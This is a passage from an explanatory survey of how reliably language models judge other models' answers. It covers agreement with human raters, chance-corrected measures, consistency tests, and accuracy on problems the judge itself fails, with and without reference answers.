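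On the first questions, GPT-4's verdict matched a person's vote 85% of the time, and two people agreed 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. With ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement rose from about 70% when the models that wrote the answers were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. GPT-4 could therefore predict a person's preference about as well as another person could, but this doesn't show that the preferred answers were correct.

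Experts can assess things that an answer key doesn't cover, such as whether an argument is valid or which of two failed attempts came closer. But they make mistakes on hard problems, and their time is expensive. A model's explanation may also influence them. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake, while others may have given in to a persuasive argument. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the models' verdicts from their checker.

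Crowds provide far more votes but less control. On Chatbot Arena, a website that Zheng and colleagues launched in 2023, people ask two anonymous models their own question and vote for the answer they prefer. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. Voters don't have to check whether an answer is true, and on difficult questions many couldn't do so. Tan and colleagues argue that on such questions people may favour longer or more plausible-sounding solutions.

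Cao and colleagues' results show that a crowd's votes can be a poor measure of a judge's ability to recognise correct solutions. On JudgeBench, Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 59.7%, a gap of 34 points. Measured against votes from the Arena website, they scored 64.0% and 57.9%, only 6 points apart. The order can even reverse: Qwen3.5-122B scored 88.3% on JudgeBench but matched only 50.6% of the human votes from MT-Bench, while Llama 4 Scout matched 71.6%. Qwen3.5-122B's low MT-Bench score may be partly due to verdicts that the researchers' software couldn't read, which counted as errors.

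### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who vote at random will sometimes agree, so a raw percentage exaggerates how much they have in common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the following invented example, an expert and a judge each compared the same 100 pairs.

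| | Expert chose first | Expert chose second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose first | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Judge chose second | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 82 of 100 pairs. Each chose the first solution 85% of the time, so if they had chosen independently at that rate, they would be expected to agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 74.5%, of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.29. The judge agreed with the expert on only 6 of the 15 pairs where the expert preferred the second solution.

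For right-wrong pairs, a simpler remedy is to put the correct solution first in exactly half of the pairs. A judge that ignores the content will then be right half the time, however much it favours one position. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and an accuracy of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. Kappa adds no information here, because it is always twice the accuracy minus 1.

Correcting for chance matters more when judges label single answers as correct or incorrect, because one label may be much more common than the other. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested judges on answers to trivia questions, with the correct answers supplied. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, agreed with people on more than 80% of the answers, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.59. Some judges that agreed with people more than 90% of the time still gave a model a total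 score more than 10 points away from the score people gave it. The researchers chose Scott's pi over kappa because of theoretical problems with kappa. Scott's pi is a similar measure, but it calculates chance agreement from how often the two raters use each label on average. In the example above, both measures give the same result because the expert and the judge chose the first solution equally often.

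### Consistency without an answer key

The last approach needs neither human labels nor reference answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that human labels are too noisy and expensive to be the standard, and instead test whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in total. The researchers estimate that a full run costs less than $7, compared with about $82,000 for human labels.

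The first measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability, while in the hard version all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Judge | Changed after a swap, easy | Changed after a swap, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
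|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 general models, but it contradicted itself on 25% of the hard pairs. The rate of changed verdicts and the number of corrections contain almost the same information. Every pair with a changed verdict needs at least one correction, so changed verdicts on 25% of 15 pairs account for at least 3.75 of Gemini's 4.1 corrections. Cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can explain only a small part of the total.

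The same test on 20 graduate students gave 14.5% on the easy version and 33.2% on the hard one. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that human judgement is unreliable. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the figures include ordinary disagreement between people, whereas each model was compared with itself.

Feng and colleagues also argue that their second measure can stand in for accuracy. The true order of the answers is a ranking, so if a judge's verdicts fit no ranking, at least as many of them must be wrong as would have to change to fit one. By this argument, Gemini got at least 4.1 of its 30 verdicts (about 14%) wrong on an average hard question. The reasoning is sound if a true order exists, but it gives only a minimum number of errors.

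The counting question shows how far the true number of errors can be from that minimum. Suppose a judge always prefers the shorter solution. It ranks the solutions B, C, D, A and gives the same verdict whichever solution in a pair comes first, so both of SAGE's measures are zero, a perfect score. But B and C are the wrong solutions, so the judge chooses wrongly in all four pairs that contain one right and one wrong solution. Any fixed rule gives consistent verdicts, even if it is unrelated to correctness.

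In practice, consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the second measure had a rank correlation of 0.88 with error rates on questions that had known labels, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the models range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation is much weaker evidence that making a given judge more consistent would make it more accurate. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by adding sample judgements to the prompt, but warned that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy.

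Inconsistency is also imperfect evidence of a bad judge. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. On the school texts, Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders only 22% of the time, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Most of Gemma's reversals were on texts of similar quality, where an error has little effect on the ranking. Only consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart clearly predicted a good ranking.

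If only one of two solutions is correct and the judge must choose between them, a choice that changes with the order means that one of its two verdicts is wrong, however similar the solutions look. A judge that changes its choice on 25% of such pairs therefore can't average more than 87.5% accuracy over both orders. Swapping the order can expose guessing without an answer key, but it can't detect a mistake that the judge makes in both orders.

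Agreement between different judges has the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues tested three companies' models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 labelled pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote raised accuracy only to 93.3%. Their agreement is good evidence on pairs like these, where each judge is usually right. On problems that none of the three can solve, they may agree because they share a mistake, and only an outside standard can show whether they do.

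## Can a model tell right from wrong on problems it fails?

To test this directly, researchers need to know whether the judge can answer each problem and whether it picks the correct solution from a pair with one right and one wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues recorded both in *No Free Labels* (2025), using questions with expert-graded solutions. The April 2026 revision reports each judge's results separately for the questions it had answered correctly and those it had not.

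### Finance questions with expert grades

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote the 160 questions of BFF-Bench, each with a full solution. Each question took about an hour to write and check. In one, a business leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the solver must work out how the lease affects the accounts after nine months. This requires knowing that accounting rules allow the business to spread the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years. The expense for nine months is therefore $7,875, although the business has paid only $3,000.

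The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, but 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, so the researchers rewrote them.

Six models answered all 200 questions, and people graded each of the 1,200 solutions three times, producing a set of grades called VERDICTS. A solution with any error counted as wrong, so a model could "fail" a question even if it reached the right final answer through a faulty step. The researchers removed solutions without a clear majority grade, then formed 604 pairs of one right and one wrong solution.

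Five of the six models, all from 2024, then acted as judges. They compared each pair in both orders and could reason before choosing. Each verdict was the majority of five attempts, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The judges worked without a reference answer, then with their own answer as the reference, and then with the expert's solution. The table gives their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

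| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
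| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A kappa of k corresponds here to a comparison accuracy of about (1 + k)/2, with some error because of the ties. Without a reference, GPT-4o judged about 89% of pairs correctly on questions it had solved and 65% on questions it had failed. Llama's accuracy fell from about 90% to 70%, and Phi-4's from 84% to 46%.

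Krumdick and colleagues conclude that judges without a correct reference agree well with experts only on questions they can answer. For most of the judges, agreement is much lower on questions they fail. But four of the five, all except Phi-4, still did better than chance on those questions, according to the paper's margins of error. These four were doing more than matching the solutions against their own recorded wrong answers, because that alone could not score above 50%.

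The models may have solved some of the questions at a second attempt, while judging. If a judge solves some of the questions it had failed and guesses on the rest, its kappa equals the share it solves, so GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 could mean that it solved 30% of those questions. This is plausible because GPT-4o had only one recorded attempt at answering each question but judged each pair ten times.

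The two solutions in a pair came from different models, so one may have looked better even to a judge that couldn't answer the question. Without a reference, the best of five reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, reached a kappa of 0.44 over all pairs.

However, the judges may be better on failed questions than their scores suggest, because they had written some of the solutions themselves. When a judge's own solution appears in a pair, it is the wrong one if the judge failed the question and the right one if the judge solved it. Favouring its own work therefore lowers a judge's accuracy on failed questions and raises it on solved ones. Suppose three of the six solutions to a failed question are wrong. The judge's own solution is then in a third of the right-wrong pairs, and a judge that always chose it, but was right in 75% of the other pairs, would score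 only 50%. When judges graded solutions one at a time, Krumdick and colleagues found that they accepted their own wrong solutions more often than other models' wrong solutions. They don't give pairwise results without the judges' own solutions, so the effect on the table is unknown.

The evidence on failed questions is also thin. GPT-4o failed only about 60 of the 200, and several pairs come from the same question, so the true margins of error may be wider than the published ones.

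### What a correct reference changes

On questions the judges had failed themselves, giving them the expert's solution as a reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 and Llama's from 0.39 to 0.92. Llama then judged solutions to these questions almost as well as solutions to the ones it had solved. A reference should have helped much less if the judges had gone wrong because solutions to hard questions are difficult to follow, or because they favoured style over correctness. They seem to have been mostly able to read and compare the solutions but unable to work out which answer was right. *Reference-Guided Verdict* similarly reported in 2024 that models given a reference accurately judged answers even to questions they had got wrong themselves.

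The effect of giving judges their own answers as references supports this explanation. The prompt described the reference as always correct, so a judge's own wrong answer should mislead it. Kappa on failed questions fell for four judges and stayed the same for Phi-4, but the fall was small compared with the gain from the expert's solution. GPT-4o scored 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own wrong answer and 0.83 with the expert's solution, so without a reference it was probably already relying heavily on its own wrong answer or a similar one.

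The no-reference results may be flawed. For follow-up questions, the paper's appendix prints the instructions for comparing two solutions under the heading for grading one, and vice versa. This is probably a misprint, but if the judges received the swapped instructions, their scores without a reference would be too low. The runs with the judges' own answers used different prompts and show a similar drop on failed questions, so the main result doesn't depend on this.

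A reference doesn't need to come from an expert. In a further test, Krumdick and colleagues used only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and averaged the results over the five judges. On questions that the judge itself had failed, kappa was 0.22 without a reference, 0.52 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.57 with the expert's. A reference taken from a different question gave 0.09. The judges benefited from having the correct answer, so for many purposes a person may only need to check a model's answer instead of writing one.

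A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. When the researchers edited the expert solutions to reach false conclusions, judges began to reject correct solutions. GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference. For example, when an edited reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o identified the mistake and accepted the correct solution. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict systematically by replacing correct reference answers with false ones, and found that scores become unreliable when the reference contradicts what the judge has learned. A judge that has learned something false may therefore also resist a correct reference.

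Part of the gain from a reference also comes from letting the judge approve a correct answer by checking that it matches the reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers. It was 0.645 when the judge had only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also had the relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 when it had the reference answer instead of that knowledge. For summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, the reference made judging worse because the judge faulted correct sentences that the reference didn't contain. High accuracy with a reference therefore shows that a judge can recognise a known answer, but not that it can follow a difficult argument.

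### Generous grades without a reference

The judges did even worse when they had to label a single solution as correct or incorrect. On failed questions, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 without a reference answer and from 0.56 to 0.81 with the expert's reference answer. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) reports that, in tests covering three languages, judges without a reference usually erred by giving too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the judges' decisions in some settings, and the changes mostly agreed with a sample of human judgements.

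*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found a similar change in examination marking. With a rubric, small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones. Without it, scores rose, the judges disagreed more, and the amount of reasoning mattered again. The paper describes this as grading turning back into answering. Most of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained.

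Pairwise comparison avoids part of this problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) attributes the generous ratings to how good most responses seem when judged alone, and notes that showing two together can help. A judge that would approve both solutions still has to choose one. This may be why GPT-4o's kappa on questions it failed was 0.30 for pairs but 0.16 for single solutions. But Krumdick and colleagues warn against using such differences to rank the two formats, because every pair was built to contain exactly one correct solution.

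### Misjudging problems the judge can solve

Knowing the answer isn't always enough either. *S2J*, a paper from September 2025, measures how often judges fail on problems they have solved. Let s = 1 if a model solves a problem on its own and s = 0 if it doesn't, and let j = 1 if it picks the correct solution from a pair and j = 0 if it picks the wrong one. The *solve-to-judge gap* is

P(j = 0 | s = 1),

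the probability that the model misjudges a pair given that it can solve the problem. The researchers tested 12 judges on up to 512 pairs each from MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Their main text puts the average gap between 14.9% and 35.2%, depending on the judge, while the detailed results in the appendix run from 13.9% to 37.3%.

Across models, better solvers were generally better judges. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B solved 50% of the problems on average and judged 60% of the pairs correctly. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 solved 82% and judged 79% correctly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that models with higher solving accuracy tend to verify better. One exception was the 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning, which solved 60% of the GPQA questions, almost twice as many as Qwen2.5-7B, but judged fewer pairs correctly (46%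 against 51%).

When the researchers put the true answer in the prompt, the larger judges picked the correct solution 93% to 97% of the time. The smaller ones reached only 83% to 92%, although the paper describes all the judges as converging on about 95%. Most of the larger judges' errors come from lacking the right answer. The smaller judges also often fail to use the answer when it is given to them.

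In one of the paper's examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the problem asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly by itself. As a judge, it then praised a solution that halved the 4 to get the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and rejected the one that reached 10. The researchers conclude that models solve problems less well while judging than when they are asked only for an answer.

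### Accuracy on the problems the judge fails

The probability that matters most here is P(j = 1 | s = 0), the chance of a correct verdict on a failed problem. The earlier calculation for one judge in *S2J* works for all 12. If S is the share of problems solved, J the overall judging accuracy and g the solve-to-judge gap, then

P(j = 1 | s = 0) = (J − S(1 − g)) / (1 − S).

The table shows five judges' accuracy on solved and failed problems. RM-R1-32B is the larger R1-trained model, trained further as a judge.

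| Judge | MATH, solved | MATH, failed | MMLU-Pro, solved | MMLU-Pro, failed | GPQA, solved | GPQA, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 68% | 66% | 57% | 56% | 49% |
| R1-trained Qwen, 7B | 85% | 72% | 72% | 50% | 53% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 68% | 76% | 59% | 63% | 51% |
| R1-trained Qwen, 32B | 93% | 94% | 83% | 60% | 76% | 42% |
| RM-R1-32B | 95% | 87% | 87% | 58% | 76% | 48% |

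Whether a model can tell right from wrong on problems it fails depends strongly on the kind of problem. Across all 12 judges, accuracy on failed problems ranges from 65% to 94% on MATH, from 50% to 64% on MMLU-Pro and from 36% to 54% on GPQA.

Qwen2.5-7B was as accurate at judging solutions to MATH problems it had failed as to those it had solved. This contradicts the view that a judge is reliable only where it knows the answer, although 66% accuracy isn't very reliable in either case. The larger R1-trained model's 94% accuracy is less informative because the model failed only about 45 MATH problems and, having solved 91% of the set on one attempt, would probably solve many of the rest on another.

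The results on GPQA were the opposite. No judge was clearly better than a coin toss on the questions it had failed, and two did much worse. Matching helps to explain this. GPQA questions have four options, so if a judge's wrong answer were equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones, it would be the same as the wrong solution's answer a third of the time. If the judge relied only on matching, the formula derived earlier would put its accuracy at (1 − 1/3)/2, or 33%. The small R1-trained model scored 36%, so it may have chosen the solution that shared its mistake and guessed when neither did. Unclear or missing verdicts could also have lowered its score, since it judged only 73% of GPQA pairs correctly even with the true answer in the prompt.

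MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so wrong answers coincide less often and matching would give about 44%. All 12 judges exceeded this, but most by a smaller margin than on MATH.

A likely reason for the difference between subjects is that a judge can check a step in a mathematical solution by redoing the calculation, regardless of what final answer it would give. A science question may depend on a fact, and a model that lacks the fact can't use it to solve the problem or to judge solutions. Models can sometimes recognise facts they can't recall, but Davidson and colleagues found this advantage only within a certain range of exposure to the fact in training.

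### Training a judge to solve first

*S2J* is also the name of a training method meant to close the solve-to-judge gap. The judge is prompted to solve the problem itself before comparing the two solutions. During training, it gets a reward of 0.5 if its own answer is correct and another 0.5 if its verdict is correct. For tasks such as creative writing, which have no correct answer, a separate scoring model rates the judge's own text and the two responses. The judge gets the solving reward if its text scores closer to the better response than to the worse one. Reinforcement learning then makes the judge more likely to produce outputs that earn higher rewards.

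The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs. The model's average gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, and its judging accuracy on four benchmarks rose from about 67% to 72.7%. They also tried each reward alone.

| Training | Solve-to-judge gap | Accuracy on pairs with a known correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Reward for solving only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Reward for judging only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
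| Both rewards | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding the judge only for its own solution made its verdicts worse, so getting better at solving problems doesn't automatically make a model better at judging solutions. The model had to learn to use its own solution when comparing the others.

This is useful for problems that the judge can solve, but it could reduce accuracy on the others. A judge that has learned to trust its own solution will be misled when that solution is wrong, much as GPT-4o was when it received its own wrong answers as references. *S2J* doesn't give the trained judge's solving rate, so readers can't calculate the judge's accuracy on the problems it fails. The smaller gap therefore isn't evidence that the method helps with problems the judge can't solve.

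### Newer reasoning models

The models used as judges in both papers are now old. Among studies from 2026, *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) comes closest to repeating the split between solved and failed problems. Zhang, Fu and Jin asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 to find the first wrong step in a single solution, or to report that there was none. GPT-5 was right 70.5% of the time on MATH problems it had solved and 24.6% of the time on those it had not.

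These figures are probably a poor measure of GPT-5's ability to judge. According to the paper, it solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems, which is implausibly low for this model and suggests that the scoring rejected many correct answers. The scoring of the wrong steps also looks faulty. The human labels count steps from 0, but in one example, on the tangent of 315°, GPT-4 described exactly the mistake that the annotators had marked and called it step 3 instead of step 2, which the researchers counted as an error. By the same rules, GPT-5 scored 87% on solutions without a mistake and only 7% on those with one. These two rates would produce the reported results on solved and failed problems if about 79% of the solutions in the solved group were free of mistakes, against 21% in the failed group.

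*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about how strong models judge, although it used problems that the models could solve. The researchers damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems, for example by shuffling or removing steps, but kept the right final answer. Nine models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, then graded the results. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions whose final answer was also wrong. When the final answer was right, GPT-5 caught only 51.6% of the flawed solutions, while Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83.4%. People recruited online caught 74.5% on an easier set of problems, of which they could solve 80.8%.

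Some of these flaws are debatable, since a reader can often fill in a missing step, and people were close to chance at spotting missing steps too. But the models' reasoning shows that they often solved the problem themselves and then checked that the solution had the same answer. In four open models, the researchers also replaced the internal activity produced by a right answer with that produced by a wrong one, and many verdicts changed. A judge that works this way will do very well on problems it can solve, but on a problem it fails, its main method of checking gives the wrong result. Sun and colleagues did not test how well today's strongest models compare solutions to problems they fail.

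Proofs offer a partial substitute because they often have no final answer to match. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models judged single proofs in advanced mathematics, and a rejection counted only if the model also gave a valid reason for it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of them, correctly rejected 55.8% of the invalid proofs. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b recognised more than 95% of the valid proofs but only 32% of the invalid ones. Like the older judges without a reference, these models tend to approve wrong work, and those with stronger general reasoning were not always better at checking.

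Models that write proofs well don't necessarily compare them well. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) contains 250 pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Models trained to write such proofs were much worse at picking the correct one than models trained as judges, and most of the models tested did no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the proof-writing models had trained only on correct proofs and so had never learned what errors look like.

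## Which problems and which errors defeat a judge?

Zhou and colleagues studied judges that label solutions one at a time, and measured separately how often they reject right solutions and how often they approve wrong ones. The judges rejected right solutions mainly when the problem was hard, and approved wrong ones mainly when a strong model had written them.

### Measuring the two failures

The study had 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, both write and judge solutions. It used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. For each problem, the researchers drew eight of each model's 64 attempts, four correct and four incorrect where possible. The judges had no reference answer and wrote out their reasoning before labelling a solution correct or incorrect.

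The *true positive rate* is the share of correct solutions that a judge approves, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Their average, the balanced accuracy, is 50% for a judge that approves everything, rejects everything or guesses at random.

### Hard problems

Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average pass rate and sorted the problems into four equal groups. The true positive rate rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, across subjects and model families. The true negative rate showed no regular pattern. The true positive rate followed the same trend under two other judging prompts, including one that told the judge to solve the problem first.

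One of their examples suggests why. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two matching balls among the six in his bag, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o, as the judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution because the solution's answer was different.

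To see how common this is, the researchers had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's wrong rejections and look for cases in which GPT-4o had worked out at least part of the answer itself and made a mistake. On hard problems, it found such mistakes in 39.1% of the wrong rejections, which leaves most of them unexplained. Some of the rest may have been reasonable, because a solution can reach the right answer by luck or bad reasoning, and such solutions probably make up a larger share of the right ones when few attempts succeed. The answer key can also be debatable. In one question, the premise is that platypuses are mammals, and the task is to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer in the key is "uncertain", since no premise rules out a reptile that is also a mammal, but the judge rejected that answer in favour of "no".

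A judge that relies entirely on matching would produce much the same pattern. It approves a right solution only if it solves the problem itself, which happens with probability s. It approves a wrong solution only if its own answer is wrong in the same way. With c again standing for the chance that a wrong answer of the judge's coincides with the wrong solution's,

true positive rate = s, and true negative rate = 1 − (1 − s)c.

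| Judge solves the problem | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions rejected (c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 90% | 97% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 85% |
| 10% of the time | 10% | 73% |

As the problems get harder, the first rate falls sharply and the second falls much less. Real judges do more than match, but the more they rely on matching, the more closely their rates will follow this pattern.

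On the hardest language questions, balanced accuracy fell below 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to judges comparing a solution's answer with their own on questions that have only three or four possible answers. With three options, a judge that never solves the problem rejects every right solution. Its wrong answer matches a wrong solution's answer half the time, so it rejects only half of the wrong solutions, and its balanced accuracy is 25%.

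Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a label also approved more of the right solutions as problems became easier, but they rejected more of the wrong ones as well. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help a judge find errors mostly on problems that are easy enough for it.

### Strong authors

In one problem, two people each choose a random number from the first six primes, and the solver must find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both numbers are odd, which happens in 25 of 36 cases, or if both are 2, which adds one more, so the answer is 26/36. Llama 3.1 8B listed these cases correctly but then added the cases with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people choose 2 and answered 25/36. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught Llama's contradiction and worked out the right answer in the process, but then approved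 GPT-4o's solution.

GPT-4o's solution is consistent, and its only error is a missing case. Zhou and colleagues found that such errors are typical of strong models. They had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These flaws were rarer in wrong solutions written by stronger models.

How well a judge rejects wrong solutions can depend heavily on which model wrote them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The true positive rate, the share of correct solutions accepted, varied much less with the author and was mostly above 70%.

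Those two figures may exaggerate the effect of strength. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both come from Alibaba, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that judges approve more wrong solutions when the author's solutions resemble their own. Errors in the answer key could also contribute. To compare authors fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. A problem with a mistaken key easily meets that condition, and a strong author's solution that was marked wrong may be right. Neither explanation is likely to account for the whole trend, which held for nearly all the judges and in all three subjects.

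A judge is therefore most useful for filtering the work of weaker authors. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 2 27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than the 9B version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap between their approved solutions was only 2.5 points. A judge's accuracy can be a poor measure of how well it filters. If an author is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves all of its solutions is 90% accurate but filters out nothing. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* instead subtracts the author's accuracy from the share of approved solutions that are right, which gives that judge a score of zero.

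### Better solvers as judges

Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were better judges overall, but that the relationship depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, where 40% to 50% of all attempts succeeded, judging improved almost linearly with solving ability (correlations above 0.9). On hard mathematics problems, where 10% to 30% succeeded, balanced accuracy rose with solving ability at first, then levelled off at around 65%. On hard problems in the other two subjects, balanced accuracy hardly changed with solving ability.

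The researchers interpret this as a threshold that a judge must reach in solving hard problems before further ability improves its judging. They observed only the range where judging does not improve. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as judges. No model solved much more than 60%, so the data can't show whether judging improves beyond that point.

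On the easiest mathematics problems, solving ability no longer distinguished better judges from worse ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points.

Skill at writing proofs seems to help models more in rejecting invalid proofs than in approving valid ones. *AdvancedMathBench* compares 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems. The models that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid ones for correct reasons (rank correlation 0.78). But they tended to approve fewer valid ones (−0.49), so the correlation between proof-writing and overall judging performance was only 0.21. GPT-5.5, the best prover, wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in the full set of 888, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in objecting to a conventional omission.

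How well models judge also depends on the subject. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that, relative to how well they solved the problems, models were better at checking mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than questions that depend on scientific, social or everyday knowledge. This agrees with the results on failed problems, where judges did best on MATH and worst on GPQA.

### Proofs checked step by step

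*Hard2Verify* tests judges on 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad and university competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. When these models checked their own solutions, they usually labelled more steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers infer that checking a solution tends to be easier than writing it.

This comparison used the plain share of correct labels, which a judge can raise without any skill. If a share r of the steps is right, the share of correct labels is

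r × true positive rate + (1 − r) × true negative rate.

The next table gives this formula's results for three unskilled judges, and for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at their average rates over all three authors' solutions.

| Judge | 30% of steps right | 80% of steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every step | 30% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Rejects every step | 70% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (approves 97.5% of right steps, rejects 43.7% of wrong ones) | 60% | 87% |
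| GPT-5 (94.4% and 78.7%) | 83% | 91% |

When only 30% of the steps are right, a judge that rejects every step scores 70%, more than twice the solve rate. Claude would score twice the solve rate, but still less than this judge. Beating the solve rate is therefore informative only when more than half of the steps are right.

The paper reports its main results with a better measure, the balanced F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), and it is zero for a judge that approves or rejects everything. GPT-5 scored 85.8, Gemini 83.1 and Claude 60.4, compared with 50 for a coin toss. All three models were therefore detecting errors, and GPT-5 and Gemini detected them well.

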